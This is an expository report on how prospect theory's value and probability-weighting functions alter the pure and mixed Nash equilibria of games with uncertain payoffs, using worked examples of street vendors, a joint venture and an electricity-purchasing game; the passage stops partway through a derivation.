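# How prospect theory changes the Nash equilibria of games with uncertain payoffs

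## Games with uncertain payoffs and the two ways of valuing them

Game theory studies situations in which each person's outcome depends on their own choice and the choices of others. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Prospect theory, which comes from psychology, describes how people choose among risky options. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed it in *Prospect Theory* as an alternative to expected utility theory, the standard economic model of risky choice. Both game theory and prospect theory apply when a game's payoffs are uncertain. Players then choose among lotteries, which are lists of possible payoffs with their probabilities, and the equilibria depend on how the players rank those lotteries.

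### A small game

Two street vendors, Ann and Bo, each decide in the morning whether to set up at the beach or at the market. The chance of rain is 50%. On a dry day, a vendor alone at the beach earns 12 dollars, and two vendors there earn 4 each. On a wet day, vendors at the beach earn nothing. A vendor alone at the market earns 4 dollars, and two vendors there earn 2 each, whatever the weather. The table gives their average earnings, with Ann's first.

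| | Bo: beach | Bo: market |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: beach** | 2, 2 | 6, 4 |
| **Ann: market** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

Ann and Bo are the players, and "beach" and "market" are their pure strategies, or actions. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. A player's best response is a strategy that does at least as well for them as any other strategy, given what the other players do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies.

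Suppose both vendors care only about average money. If Bo goes to the market, Ann averages 6 at the beach and 2 at the market, so the beach is Ann's best response. If Ann goes to the beach, Bo averages 4 at the market and 2 at the beach, so the market is Bo's best response. Ann at the beach and Bo at the market is therefore an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. In a third equilibrium, both vendors choose at random. If Bo goes to the beach with probability q, Ann averages 2q + 6(1 − q) there and 4q + 2(1 − q) at the market. These averages are equal when q = 2/3, so Ann then has no reason to prefer either place. If Ann also goes to the beach with probability 2/3, the same is true for Bo.

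Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. The proof relies on payoffs being linear in each player's own probabilities. If two strategies are both best responses, any mixture of them is too, so the set of best responses has no gaps. Because payoffs also vary continuously, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the others.

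Ann faces risk from both the weather and Bo. The weather is a chance move, a random event outside the players' control with known probabilities. The probabilities of Bo's choices come from the equilibrium instead of being given in advance. Ann's payoff at the market depends only on where Bo goes. If Bo is sure to be at the market, her payoff at the beach depends only on the weather. If Bo mixes and goes to the beach with probability 2/3, the beach combines both risks, and Ann gets 12 with probability 1/6 (dry, and Bo elsewhere), 4 with probability 1/3 (dry, and Bo there too) and nothing with probability 1/2.

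In *Non-cooperative games with prospect theory players and dominated strategies*, Metzger and Rieger (2018) model the weather by adding "nature" to the game as another player, with payoffs of zero. This makes no difference to a vendor who maximises average money, because a 1/6 chance affects the average in the same way whatever its source.

### Why expected utility fits games so easily

The average payoff of a gamble is a poor guide to how much people value it. *Choice Under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1990) describes a puzzle that Nicholas Bernoulli posed in 1728. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays 1 dollar if that happens on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. The average prize is infinite, yet few people would pay more than a moderate sum to play. Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli independently proposed averaging the utility of the money, u(x), instead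 of the money itself, with each further dollar adding less utility than the one before. Someone with logarithmic utility and 50,000 dollars of initial wealth would value the game at about 9 dollars.

Formally, a lottery that yields x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ has the expected utility

U = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

A game theorist can let the payoffs pass through any increasing curve u, as long as the probabilities enter as plain multipliers. Let both vendors have the utility function u(x) = √x. Being alone at the beach is a coin flip between 12 and nothing, so it is worth ½√12 = 1.73. Sharing the beach is worth ½√4 = 1, having the market alone √4 = 2, and sharing the market √2 = 1.41. These numbers replace the average takings in the table and already account for the weather. The two pure equilibria remain. In the mixed one, Ann is indifferent when q + 1.73(1 − q) = 2q + 1.41(1 −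 q), which gives q = 0.24 in place of 0.67. Vendors who dislike risk will accept the chance of rain at the beach only if they are less likely to have to share it.

Nash's proof applies unchanged, because the payoffs in the new table are still linear in the probabilities. Metzger and Rieger remark that expected utility is tailor-made for this use. They say this is no coincidence, since John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern opened their founding book on game theory with a formal treatment of utility. Most later work states payoffs as utilities from the start, which makes it easy to forget that this rests on a substantive assumption about how people value uncertain payoffs.

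That assumption is the independence axiom. If a person prefers lottery P to lottery Q, the axiom requires them to prefer a mixture of P with any third lottery R to the same mixture of Q with R. Machina points out that this is equivalent to linearity in the probabilities, and gives the usual argument for it. Suppose a coin toss yields R on tails and, on heads, whichever of P and Q you named beforehand. Your choice matters only if the coin lands heads, and then you get the lottery you named, so you ought to name the one you prefer. In Ann's case, if two plans have the same outcome whenever Bo is at the beach, she should choose between them only by what happens when Bo is at the market.

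People do not reliably maximise expected utility. Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 respondents to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% took the certain sum. When the choice was between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the chance of 4,000. The second problem divides both chances of winning by four. If u(0) = 0, an expected-utility maximiser compares u(3,000) with 0.8u(4,000) in both problems, so their preference must be the same in both.

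People may keep violating the axiom even after somebody explains the coin argument to them. Machina cites three experiments on closely related problems in which the subjects read arguments for and against the axiom. There was no predominant swing towards the expected-utility answers in any of the three. The axiom may still be good advice, but it is doubtful as a description of the players in a game.

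### The ingredients of prospect theory

The first element of prospect theory is the reference point, the payoff from which a person counts gains and losses. Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine having received 1,000 pounds and then to choose between another 500 for sure and an even chance of another 1,000. They asked a second group to imagine having received 2,000 and then to choose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups faced the same choice in terms of final wealth: 1,500 for certain, or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. In the first group 84% took the sure option, while in the second 69% gambled. The respondents ignored the initial gift and reacted to the changes.

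A value function v assigns a subjective value to each change x from the reference point, with v(0) = 0. It flattens out in both directions, so the step from 100 to 200 matters more than the step from 1,100 to 1,200. It is therefore concave for gains and convex for losses, which by itself favours caution when the outcomes are gains and gambling when they are losses.

The function is also steeper below zero than above it, so a loss lowers value by more than an equal gain raises it. This property is called loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured it by asking students how large a gain would make an even-chance gamble acceptable. The median answer was 101 dollars when the possible loss was 50 dollars, and 202 dollars when it was 100 dollars.

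A separate function, the probability weighting function w, transforms probabilities, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. Typically, w(p) is greater than p when p is small and less than p when p is moderate or large. In the 1992 data, the median student valued a 5% chance of winning 100 dollars at 14 dollars, almost three times its expected value, and a 95% chance at only 78 dollars. Attitudes to risk reverse for losses. A 5% chance of losing 100 dollars was as bad as a sure loss of 8 dollars, and a 95% chance was only as bad as a sure loss of 84 dollars.

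A person's decision weight for an outcome can differ from its probability even when they know the probability. For example, someone may know that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads and still give a prize for heads a weight of less than one half.

### The two formulas

The 1979 version, original prospect theory (PT), weights the probability of each outcome separately. Kahneman and Tversky stated it for lotteries with at most two non-zero outcomes, x with probability p and y with probability q:

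V = w(p)v(x) + w(q)v(y).

Kahneman and Tversky made an exception for lotteries that are certain to bring a gain or certain to bring a loss. The person first sets aside the smaller amount y, which is certain in either case, and weights only the difference in value between x and y: V = v(y) + w(p)[v(x) − v(y)]. Games can easily have more than two outcomes, and Metzger and Rieger, following earlier work, extend the first formula to a sum of terms w(p)v(x) over all outcomes.

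Tversky and Kahneman saw two faults in separate weighting. It does not extend readily to lotteries with many outcomes, and it can favour a lottery over another that is plainly better. Cumulative prospect theory (CPT), their 1992 version, repairs both by applying the curve to cumulative probabilities, with one curve w⁺ for gains and another, w⁻, for losses. The value of a lottery is again a sum of weights times values, but now

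- the weight of a gain x is w⁺(probability of x or better) − w⁺(probability of better than x);
- the weight of a loss x is w⁻(probability of x or worse) − w⁻(probability of worse than x).

The weight on an outcome thus depends on how much it adds to the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly. The best and worst outcomes fall where the curve is steep, so they tend to get extra weight when they are improbable, while outcomes in between tend to get less.

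For the curves themselves Tversky and Kahneman chose these forms:

- v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses;
- w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

These four numbers recur throughout the literature on games. They are medians of individual estimates for 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who compared 56 two-outcome lotteries with series of sure amounts and also judged a handful of gambles that could either win or lose money. The students received a flat 25 dollars regardless of their choices. Their answers were noisy, and when a lottery was repeated in another session, the two valuations correlated at only 0.55 on average. The qualitative pattern was much more consistent. Of the 25 students, 22 were risk seeking for small chances of gain and large chances of loss, and risk averse for large chances of gain and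 small chances of loss. Tversky and Kahneman endorsed the weighting formula only for probabilities between about 0.05 and 0.95. The parameters are best treated as a convenient default, and a result that holds only near them deserves some suspicion.

### One lottery, three valuations

Suppose each vendor pays 3 dollars for the day's licence and counts gains and losses after subtracting that fee. Bo goes to the beach with probability 2/3, which would make Ann indifferent about where to go if she maximised average money. If Ann goes to the beach, she gains 9 dollars with probability 1/6, gains 1 dollar with probability 1/3 and loses 3 dollars with probability 1/2.

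**Expected payoff.** The average is (1/6)(9) + (1/3)(1) − (1/2)(3) = 0.33, a gain of 33 cents.

Under the square-root utility function used earlier, the beach's possible takings of 12, 4 and 0 give an expected utility of (1/6)(3.46) + (1/3)(2) + 0 = 1.24. A sure taking of 1.55 has the same utility, so after the licence fee the beach is as good as a certain loss of 1.45.

**CPT** first assigns values to the outcomes: v(9) = 6.91, v(1) = 1 and v(−3) = −5.92. The loss of 3 weighs nearly as much as the gain of 9.

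The best outcome gets a weight of w⁺(1/6) = 0.239. The chance of gaining at least 1 is 1/2, and w⁺(1/2) = 0.421, so the middle outcome gets 0.421 − 0.239 = 0.182. The loss gets w⁻(1/2) = 0.454. The weights add up to 0.87. In Tversky and Kahneman's theory, they need not add up to one when a lottery has both gains and losses, because gains and losses have separate weighting curves.

The value is (0.239)(6.91) + (0.182)(1) − (0.454)(5.92) = −0.85, the same as that of a sure loss of 33 cents. The weight on winning 9 is 0.239, far above its probability of 1/6, while the weights on the other two outcomes are below their probabilities.

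Weighting each outcome separately, as in PT, but with the same curves, would change only the middle term. The gain of 1 would get a weight of w⁺(1/3) = 0.336 instead of 0.182, and the total would be −0.70.

With prospect theory, it also matters whether probabilities are weighted before or after they are multiplied, an issue that does not arise under expected utility. The 1/6 chance of a 9-dollar gain is the product of a 1/2 chance of dry weather and a 1/3 chance that Bo is elsewhere. If Ann weights the joint probability, she gets 0.239, well above 1/6. If she weights the two probabilities first and then multiplies them, she gets (0.421)(0.336) = 0.141, which is below 1/6. Metzger and Rieger allow both procedures for PT but use only the joint one for CPT. Their results hold either way, but in a numerical example the choice can determine whether an event is overweighted or underweighted.

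### Where expected utility ends

The CPT valuation of a lottery differs from its average monetary payoff in several ways, only some of which are departures from expected utility. Phade and Anantharam (2020), in *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players*, note that if the weighting functions are w(p) = p, the CPT value of a lottery is its expected utility, with v as the utility function. If the reference point is fixed, v is a single curve with a kink at that point. The kink represents loss aversion and the convex stretch below it represents a taste for gambling over losses, so an expected-utility maximiser may have both attitudes.

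Suppose, for example, that the vendors value payoffs with v, using the licence fee as the reference point and leaving the probabilities unweighted. Being alone at the beach is then worth ½(6.91) − ½(5.92) = 0.50, and sharing it is worth ½(1) − ½(5.92) = −2.46. The market is worth 1 to a vendor alone and −2.25 to each of two. With these values in the table, the method used for the square root gives the same pure equilibria and a mixed equilibrium with q = 0.44. The values come from prospect theory, but the method is still von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and Nash's theorem applies unchanged.

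In the framing experiments, one group imagined receiving 1,000 pounds and the other imagined receiving 2,000. Even with a fixed reference point in each problem, there is still no single utility function over final wealth that fits both groups' choices. The two groups faced different problems, each with its own reference point. Within one game, where the reference point is fixed, the players' choices obey the independence axiom.

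Any claim about how prospect theory changes equilibria therefore needs two benchmarks. The expected-payoff benchmark is the set of equilibria when every player maximises their average monetary payoff. The same-curvature benchmark is the set of equilibria when every player maximises expected utility, with the prospect-theory value function as the utility function and unweighted probabilities. In the vendors' game, the mixed equilibrium is at 0.67 under the first benchmark and 0.44 under the second.

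Published work does not always distinguish the two ways of valuing payoffs. *How Irrationality Shapes Nash Equilibria* (Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić, 2025) compares an "EUT" game, in which players maximise the average outcome, with a "PT" game, in which they maximise the average of a concave value function without probability weighting. In this report's terms, the first is the expected-payoff benchmark and the second is expected utility with a risk-averse utility function. The comparison usefully isolates the effect of curvature, but assuming risk aversion, without prospect theory, would give the same equilibria.

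Two features of prospect theory depart from expected utility. The first is probability weighting, which makes a lottery's value nonlinear in its probabilities and violates betweenness, the property that a mixture of two lotteries is never better than both or worse than both. The second is a reference point that depends on how the game is played, as when Ann measures gains and losses against the day's trade she expects, given Bo's habits. A change in Bo's probabilities then changes both the lottery Ann faces and the value function she applies to it. Keskin (2016), in *Equilibrium Notions for Agents with Cumulative Prospect Theory Preferences*, combined probability weighting, loss aversion and reference dependence in the theory of finite games.

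Phade and Anantharam observe that if a game has no chance move, its pure equilibria do not depend on the reference point, the value function or the weighting. In a pure equilibrium every player is sure what the others will do, so each action leads to a sure payoff and there are no probabilities to weight. For a given reference point, an increasing value function ranks sure payoffs in the same order as money does.

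When a game includes lotteries, using the second benchmark can reverse how we interpret a result. For each action, the next table gives the sure gain or loss, after the licence, that Ann values as much as that action when Bo goes to the beach with probability 2/3.

| How Ann values lotteries | Beach | Market |
|---|---|---|
| Average money | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Expected utility, square root of takings | −1.45 | +0.26 |
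| Expected utility, with v as the utility function | −0.62 | −0.02 |
| CPT | −0.33 | −0.09 |

The beach appears less attractive to Ann under CPT than under average money. The third row shows that this is due to curvature and loss aversion, which lower the beach's value from +0.33 to −0.62. Probability weighting then raises it part of the way back, because it inflates the small chance of a dry day without Bo. At the market, weighting lowers the value slightly.

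## How chance moves let pure equilibria appear and disappear

Published results seem to conflict on whether prospect theory changes a game's pure equilibria. *On the Geometry of Nash and Correlated Equilibria* (Phade and Anantharam, 2017) restates a theorem by Keskin that a finite game has the same pure equilibria under cumulative prospect theory (CPT) as under expected utility. Metzger and Rieger reach the same conclusion for both versions of prospect theory, with any increasing value function and any weighting function. But a 2025 paper by Krishnan K.S. and colleagues, which studies pure equilibria, aims to show how prospect theory can create new equilibria and eliminate existing ones.

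Both findings are correct, and they don't conflict because they concern different kinds of game. The theorem covers games in which every combination of pure actions pays each player a definite sum. In the 2025 paper, each player i chooses a quantity xᵢ, has a target yᵢ, and pays a random price on the difference yᵢ − xᵢ. A player who misses the target therefore faces a lottery even when everyone plays a pure action.

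### When every pure outcome is a sure payoff

In a game without chance moves, a player who knows what the others will do chooses only among certain payoffs. Every increasing value function ranks these payoffs by size, so prospect theory does not change the pure equilibria.

In Keskin's definition, the reference point can depend on the whole combination of strategies, but a player who considers switching keeps the reference point of the current combination. Because the reference point stays fixed during this comparison, v still ranks sure sums by size. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, restate the result for players whose reference point is the payoff they expect in equilibrium. They use it in simulations of two-player games that pair "human" players with CPT preferences and "AI" players who maximise expected utility.

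The argument fails if Ann's reference point changes when she switches actions. If she measured each action's payoff against itself, every sure sum would be worth zero to her, and she would be content with any action.

The theorem about pure equilibria also does not hold if there is a chance move. Metzger and Rieger treat nature as an extra player that always mixes, with the known probabilities. A combination of strategies that is pure for Ann and Bo is therefore mixed in the enlarged game, so the theorem does not cover it.

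### A safe job and a joint venture

Suppose Ann and Bo each choose between a job that pays s dollars for certain and a joint venture. If both join the venture, it pays each of them X dollars with probability p and otherwise nothing. If only one joins, that person gets nothing.

| | Bo: Safe | Bo: Joint |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Safe** | s, s | s, 0 |
| **Ann: Joint** | 0, s | X each with probability p, otherwise 0, 0 |

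Both players have a reference point of zero, so no payoff counts as a loss and loss aversion doesn't affect their choices. Their value function is v(x) = x^0.88 and their probability weighting curve has γ = 0.61, both as estimated by Tversky and Kahneman in 1992. In Game A, the safe job pays 45 dollars and the venture offers a 50% chance of 100 dollars. In Game B, the safe job pays 12 dollars and the venture offers a 1% chance of 1,000 dollars.

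Both players choosing Safe is always an equilibrium, since joining alone pays nothing. Both choosing Joint is also an equilibrium if each player, sure that the other will join, values the venture at least as highly as the safe job. The table shows these values.

| How players value lotteries | Game A: Safe | Game A: Joint | Game B: Safe | Game B: Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average money | 45 | 50 | 12 | 10 |
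| Expected utility, with v as the utility function | 28.5 | 28.8 | 8.9 | 4.4 |
| CPT | 28.5 | 24.2 | 8.9 | 24.1 |

In Game A, both-Joint is an equilibrium in the expected-payoff benchmark and, narrowly, in the same-curvature benchmark. It is not an equilibrium under CPT, because a 50% chance gets a weight of only 0.421. In Game B, both-Joint is an equilibrium under CPT but in neither benchmark. Under CPT, the 1% chance gets a weight of 0.055, more than five times its probability, and the venture is worth almost three times as much as the safe job.

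A 1% chance lies outside the range for which Tversky and Kahneman endorsed their weighting formula, but the result also holds if the venture offers a 5% chance of 200 dollars, which has the same average of 10. The venture is then worth 5.3 with unweighted probabilities and 13.9 under CPT, compared with 8.9 for the safe job.

The mixed equilibrium appears and disappears together with the both-Joint equilibrium. Let q be the probability that Bo joins, so that Ann's chance of winning X is pq. In Game A, a player who maximises average money is indifferent when 50q = 45, which gives q = 0.90. In the same-curvature benchmark, the equation is 28.77q = 28.50, which gives q = 0.99. Under CPT there is no solution, because Joint is worth less than Safe even when Bo is certain to join. Game A therefore goes from three equilibria to one under CPT, while Game B goes from one to three. In Game B's new mixed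 equilibrium, each player joins with probability 0.18 when the weighting is applied to the overall chance of winning.

This probability is also a threshold, since Ann prefers Joint if she thinks Bo is more likely than that to join. A higher safe payment raises the threshold. When the threshold reaches one, the mixed equilibrium merges with both-Joint, and if the payment rises further, neither exists. With the venture of Game A, both-Joint is an equilibrium as long as the safe job pays no more than 50 dollars in the expected-payoff benchmark, 45.5 in the same-curvature benchmark and 37.4 under CPT. With the venture of Game B, the limits are 10, 5.3 and 37.2. Curvature lowers the limit in both games, which makes cooperation harder to sustain. Probability weighting lowers it further in Game A but raises it about sevenfold in Game B.

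### What has to reverse

Both games follow a general rule. For a given combination of pure actions, each player faces one lottery if they keep their action and another for each action they could switch to while the other players keep theirs. The combination is an equilibrium exactly when no player values any of these alternatives more than their current lottery. A change in how players value lotteries can therefore create or remove a pure equilibrium only if it reverses a player's ranking of two of these lotteries.

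Destroying an equilibrium is easier than creating one, because it takes only one player with one switch that has become attractive. To create an equilibrium, the new valuation must make every previously attractive switch unattractive, for every player. Suppose Ann has CPT preferences and Bo maximises average money, the kind of pairing that Waldner and colleagues simulate. In Game A, Ann's preferences alone remove both-Joint. In Game B, both-Safe remains the only equilibrium because Bo still prefers 12 dollars to an average of 10, however confident he is that Ann will join.

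The rule concerns switches from one action to another. Players who can commit to a randomising device and who value the whole resulting lottery have more alternatives to consider. In Game B, suppose Bo is sure to join. If Ann uses a device that selects the safe job with probability 2% and the venture otherwise, her CPT value is 24.26, slightly above the 24.12 she gets from joining for certain. Both-Joint is therefore not a black-box equilibrium, although neither player would gain by simply choosing Safe.

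**Rankings that CPT cannot reverse.** One lottery first-order stochastically dominates another if, for every sum of money, it offers at least as high a chance of getting that sum or more, and for some sum a higher chance. Phade and Anantharam rearrange the CPT formula in a way that shows why dominance matters. For a lottery whose possible gains are g₁ < g₂ < …, the value is

V = w⁺(chance of at least g₁) · v(g₁) + w⁺(chance of at least g₂) · [v(g₂) − v(g₁)] + …

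In cumulative prospect theory, each term for gains is the weighted chance of gaining at least a certain amount, multiplied by the value that amount adds over the next smaller gain, or over the reference point if it is the smallest. For losses, the formula subtracts the weighted chance of losing at least each amount, multiplied by the further drop in value. Moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one raises some of the chances of gains or lowers some of the chances of losses, and never does the reverse. Phade and Anantharam compare a 60% chance of 40 and a 40% chance of 20 with equal chances of the two. Let w⁺ be the weighting function for gains and v the value function. With a reference point of zero, the two lotteries' values differ only in that v(40) − v(20) is multiplied by w⁺(0.6) in the first and w⁺(0.5) in the second, so the first is better whatever the exact shapes of w⁺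 and v.

An equilibrium survives under CPT with any increasing v and w if every player's lottery dominates all the alternatives and v is zero at the reference point. (In Metzger and Rieger's example of a CPT player who picks a dominated action, v is not zero there.) Both-Safe meets the dominance condition because a player who deviates swaps a sure s for a sure zero. Both-Joint does not, because Joint offers a better chance of the top prize but Safe offers a better chance of getting anything at all.

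The vendors' original game contains both cases. When Ann is at the beach and Bo is at the market, Bo gets 4 dollars for certain. At the beach he would get 4 on a dry day and nothing on a wet one, so no CPT player in his position would move. Ann has an even chance of 12 dollars or nothing, and would get 2 for certain if she joined Bo. Neither option dominates the other, so her choice depends on their CPT values. With the licence fee of 3 dollars as the reference point, the beach is worth 0.22 to her and the shared market −2.25, so she stays and the equilibrium survives.

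PT weights the probability of each outcome separately, so a player can choose a dominated option. Metzger and Rieger adapt an example by the economist John Quiggin in which a person chooses between a prize worth 1 for certain and a lottery over many equally likely prizes, all worth slightly less. Suppose the lottery has ten prizes, worth 0.99, 0.98 and so on down to 0.90. Each 10% chance gets a weight of 0.186 on the 1992 curve, which gives the lottery a value of 1.76. A PT player would therefore choose the lottery, even though every prize in it is worth less than the sure one.

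In games, Metzger and Rieger avoid this by applying the PT formula to each combination of the other players' actions and nature's, even where several combinations lead to the same payoff. The sure prize then also gets ten weights of 0.186, and the player prefers it. In Game A, the safe job pays 45 whether the venture would have succeeded or failed, so under the same rule it gets two weights of 0.421 and is worth 24.0, just below the 24.2 of Joint. Both-Joint therefore remains an equilibrium. If the player first adds up the probabilities of equal payoffs, the safe job is worth 28.5 and the equilibrium disappears, as it does under CPT. Whether prospect theory removes the equilibrium thus depends on which rule the players follow.

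An equilibrium is strict if any player who switches actions alone becomes worse off. A finite game has finitely many such switches, so their losses have a minimum, m > 0. If a change in the value function v or the weighting function w moves the value of each lottery by less than m/2, every switch still causes a loss and the equilibrium survives. This argument does not extend to a continuum of actions, because some switches may cause losses arbitrarily close to zero.

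How much probability weighting it takes to change the equilibria depends on m. In the same-curvature benchmark of Game A, Joint beats Safe by only 0.27, while weighting lowers Joint's value by 4.6. The equilibrium disappears when the weight of a 50% chance falls below 0.495. On the 1992 curve, this happens for any γ below about 0.89, and the estimate of 0.61 is well below that. The result in Game B is similarly robust, since both-Joint becomes an equilibrium for any γ below about 0.84.

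Whether a change in equilibria can be attributed to probability weighting depends on the curvature of the value function, x^α, where the examples use the estimate α = 0.88. In Game A, CPT removes the both-Joint equilibrium for every α up to 1. But if α were below 0.868, the equilibrium would already be missing in the same-curvature benchmark, and the change would count as an effect of ordinary risk aversion instead of probability weighting. Because the estimate is only slightly above that limit, the attribution in Game A is sensitive to small changes in α. The attribution is safe in Game B, where both-Joint is not an equilibrium for any α up to 1 without weighting, but is one with weighting for any α above about 0.65.

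### Moving the reference point

In Game A, even the choice of a fixed reference point can change the pure equilibria, which it cannot do in a game with sure payoffs. Suppose Ann and Bo regard the 45 dollars from the safe job as already theirs. The safe job then counts as zero, and the venture is an even chance of gaining 55 dollars or losing 45. Even with unweighted probabilities, the venture is worth ½(34.0) − ½(64.1) = −15.1, so loss aversion is enough to stop Both-Joint from being an equilibrium.

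Now suppose the players take the 100 dollars as their reference point and count anything less as a loss. The safe job is then a sure loss of 55, worth −76.5. The venture is an even chance of losing 100 or losing nothing, worth −64.7 with unweighted probabilities and −58.8 under CPT. Players this far below their reference point prefer to gamble, so both choosing Joint is again an equilibrium under CPT.

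Moving the reference point to the safe payment affects Game B less. With a reference point of 12 dollars, the venture offers a 1% chance of gaining 988 and a 99% chance of losing 12. Its CPT value is 23.9 − 18.9 = 4.9, so the overweighted chance of the prize still outweighs a nearly certain loss. Whether CPT creates or removes a pure equilibrium in a game with chance moves therefore depends on the players' reference points.

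### Weighting the partner and the luck together or apart

In both-Joint, the only uncertainty is whether the venture succeeds. If Ann is unsure whether Bo will join, she needs two things to go right, and a modeller has to decide what she applies her weighting curve to. For Game B there are three candidates. Each gives the value of Joint when Bo joins with probability q:

- w⁺(0.01q) · v(1,000), if Ann multiplies the probabilities first and weights the result;
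- w⁺(0.01) · w⁺(q) · v(1,000), if she weights the two probabilities separately;
- q · w⁺(0.01) · v(1,000), if she weights only the chance move and takes Bo's probability at face value.

Both-Joint is an equilibrium under all three methods, because w⁺(1) = 1, but the mixed equilibrium differs. Ann is indifferent at q = 0.18 with joint weighting, at 0.40 with separate weighting and at 0.37 if she weights only the chance move. If she thinks Bo has a 25% chance of joining, joint weighting makes the venture worth 10.9, and she joins. Separate weighting makes it worth 7.0, less than the 8.9 of the safe job, and she stays away. Joint weighting gives the venture a higher value because it applies the curve to a probability of 0.0025, which the curve inflates greatly. Separate weighting inflates the 1% only moderately and, when q is above about one third, also shrinks the probability that Bo joins.

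The CPT formula takes a finished lottery as its input, so it doesn't determine how players combine doubt about Bo with doubt about the venture. Phade and Anantharam assume that players reduce compound lotteries, that is, they multiply the probabilities along each path and add the results for paths with the same outcome before applying any weighting. This treats both kinds of doubt alike. People who think about their partner and their luck separately may not combine them this way, and which description fits better is an empirical question.

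The simplest procedure is to weight only the chance move. Metzger and Rieger call this the naïve approach, since it mimics the method that works for expected utility. The modeller computes the value of each combination of pure actions separately for each player, because two players may weight the same chance differently, then enters the values in a table and analyses it as an ordinary game. This raises no difficulty as long as no player uses a mixed strategy. *Learning Global Equilibria in Non-Concave Prospect Theoretic Games* (Krishnan K.S., Malfoy and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this kind, in which each player chooses an action from a continuous range and knows what the others do, and the weighting applies only to a random individual reward.

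The 2026 paper's formula accumulates probabilities from the worst outcome upwards, whereas Tversky and Kahneman start from the best outcome when all outcomes are gains. Either convention works, but the probability-weighting curve has to match it. Putting the 1992 curve into the 2026 formula unchanged would give the prize in Game A a weight of 1 − w⁺(0.5) = 0.58 instead of 0.42. The venture would then be worth 33.3, and both players choosing Joint would appear to remain an equilibrium.

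When a game has several chance moves, whether players weight the chances jointly or separately also affects the pure equilibria. Suppose the venture in Game B pays 1,000 dollars only if three independent things happen: Ann and Bo get a permit (a 20% chance), find a sponsor (20%) and have good weather (25%). If players weight the overall chance, which is still 1%, they value the venture at 24.1, as before, and both-Joint is an equilibrium. If they weight each of the three chances separately, the prize gets a weight of only (0.261)(0.261)(0.291) = 0.020. The venture is then worth 8.6, less than the 8.9 from the safe job, so both-Joint is not an equilibrium.

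## Curved value functions and the loss of a continuum of equilibria

In a game with finitely many actions, a small enough change in the value function cannot remove a strict equilibrium, but when players choose from a continuous range, even slight curvature can remove nearly all equilibria. In the 2025 paper by Krishnan K.S. and colleagues, a game about buying electricity has infinitely many equilibria when users maximise average money, but at most one of these remains an equilibrium if every user has a strictly concave value function.

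### Buying electricity ahead

An aggregator supplies electricity to N users. Early in the day, user i buys xᵢ units at a fixed price p. The user later consumes yᵢ units, an amount known in advance. If yᵢ is larger than xᵢ, the user buys the missing units at a random price ξ. If it is smaller, the aggregator refunds the surplus at the same random price. The users also share a penalty when their total advance purchases miss their total consumption. Write sᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ for a user's shortfall, which is negative if they bought too much, and S for the sum of all shortfalls. User i's payoff is then

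Jᵢ = bᵢ − (aᵢ/N²)S² − p·xᵢ − ξ·sᵢ,

where bᵢ is a constant benefit and aᵢ is the weight of the shared penalty.

Krishnan K.S. and colleagues simulate a version with two users, here called Ann and Bo. Ann will consume 7 units and Bo 4. Both have a = 0.5 and b = 10. The random price is 10 with probability 0.25 and 50 with probability 0.75, so it averages 40.

### Why average money fixes only the total

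If Ann buys slightly more in advance, each extra unit costs her p and saves her ξ̄ on average, where ξ̄ is the mean of the random price. It also reduces her share of the penalty at the rate 2aS/N². Her purchase is optimal when the cost equals the two savings:

p = ξ̄ + (2a/N²)S, or S = N²(p − ξ̄)/(2a).

Ann's own shortfall does not appear in this condition, and Bo's condition is the same, so the two conditions determine only the total shortfall, not how it is divided. At a fixed price of 41, S = 4, so total purchases are 7 instead of 11. Ann can buy 7 and Bo nothing, Ann can buy 5 and Bo 2, or they can split the 7 in any other way. With N users, the equilibria fill a hyperplane, a flat set with N − 1 dimensions. Each equilibrium is strict because the squared penalty gives every user a single best purchase once the others have chosen theirs.

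The same structure appears in the economics of voluntary giving. *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (Varian, 1990) analyses two people who divide their wealth between private consumption, which they value linearly, and a good that both enjoy. If they have the same taste for the good, many divisions of the contributions are equilibria, but all give the same total. If one person likes the good more, that person pays for all of it.

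Lemma 1 of the 2025 paper has a gap in the unequal case. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues let users differ in a and in the fixed price. If the ratio (pᵢ − ξ̄)/aᵢ is not the same for everyone, the users' conditions require different totals, so Lemma 1 states that there is no equilibrium. But there can still be equilibria in which somebody buys the smallest or largest permitted amount. Suppose purchases can range from 0 to 20, the price stays at 41 and Bo's a rises to 1. Ann then wants total purchases of 7 and Bo wants 9. If Bo buys 9 and Ann buys nothing, Bo has the total he wants and Ann cannot lower it by buying less, so neither gains by switching.

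*Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić, 2026) later confirms that such an equilibrium must exist. It studies games with a shared benefit and an individual random reward, which include the expected-payoff version of the electricity game. These games have a potential function, a single function that rises whenever a user gains by switching. If payoffs are continuous and each user chooses from a closed, bounded interval, the potential has a maximum, and no user can gain by moving away from it alone.

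### How curvature tilts the probabilities

Now let each user maximise the average of v(Jᵢ) for an increasing, smooth value function v. The random price takes the value ξⱼ with probability qⱼ, and Jᵢⱼ is the user's payoff at that price. Setting the derivative with respect to xᵢ to zero gives

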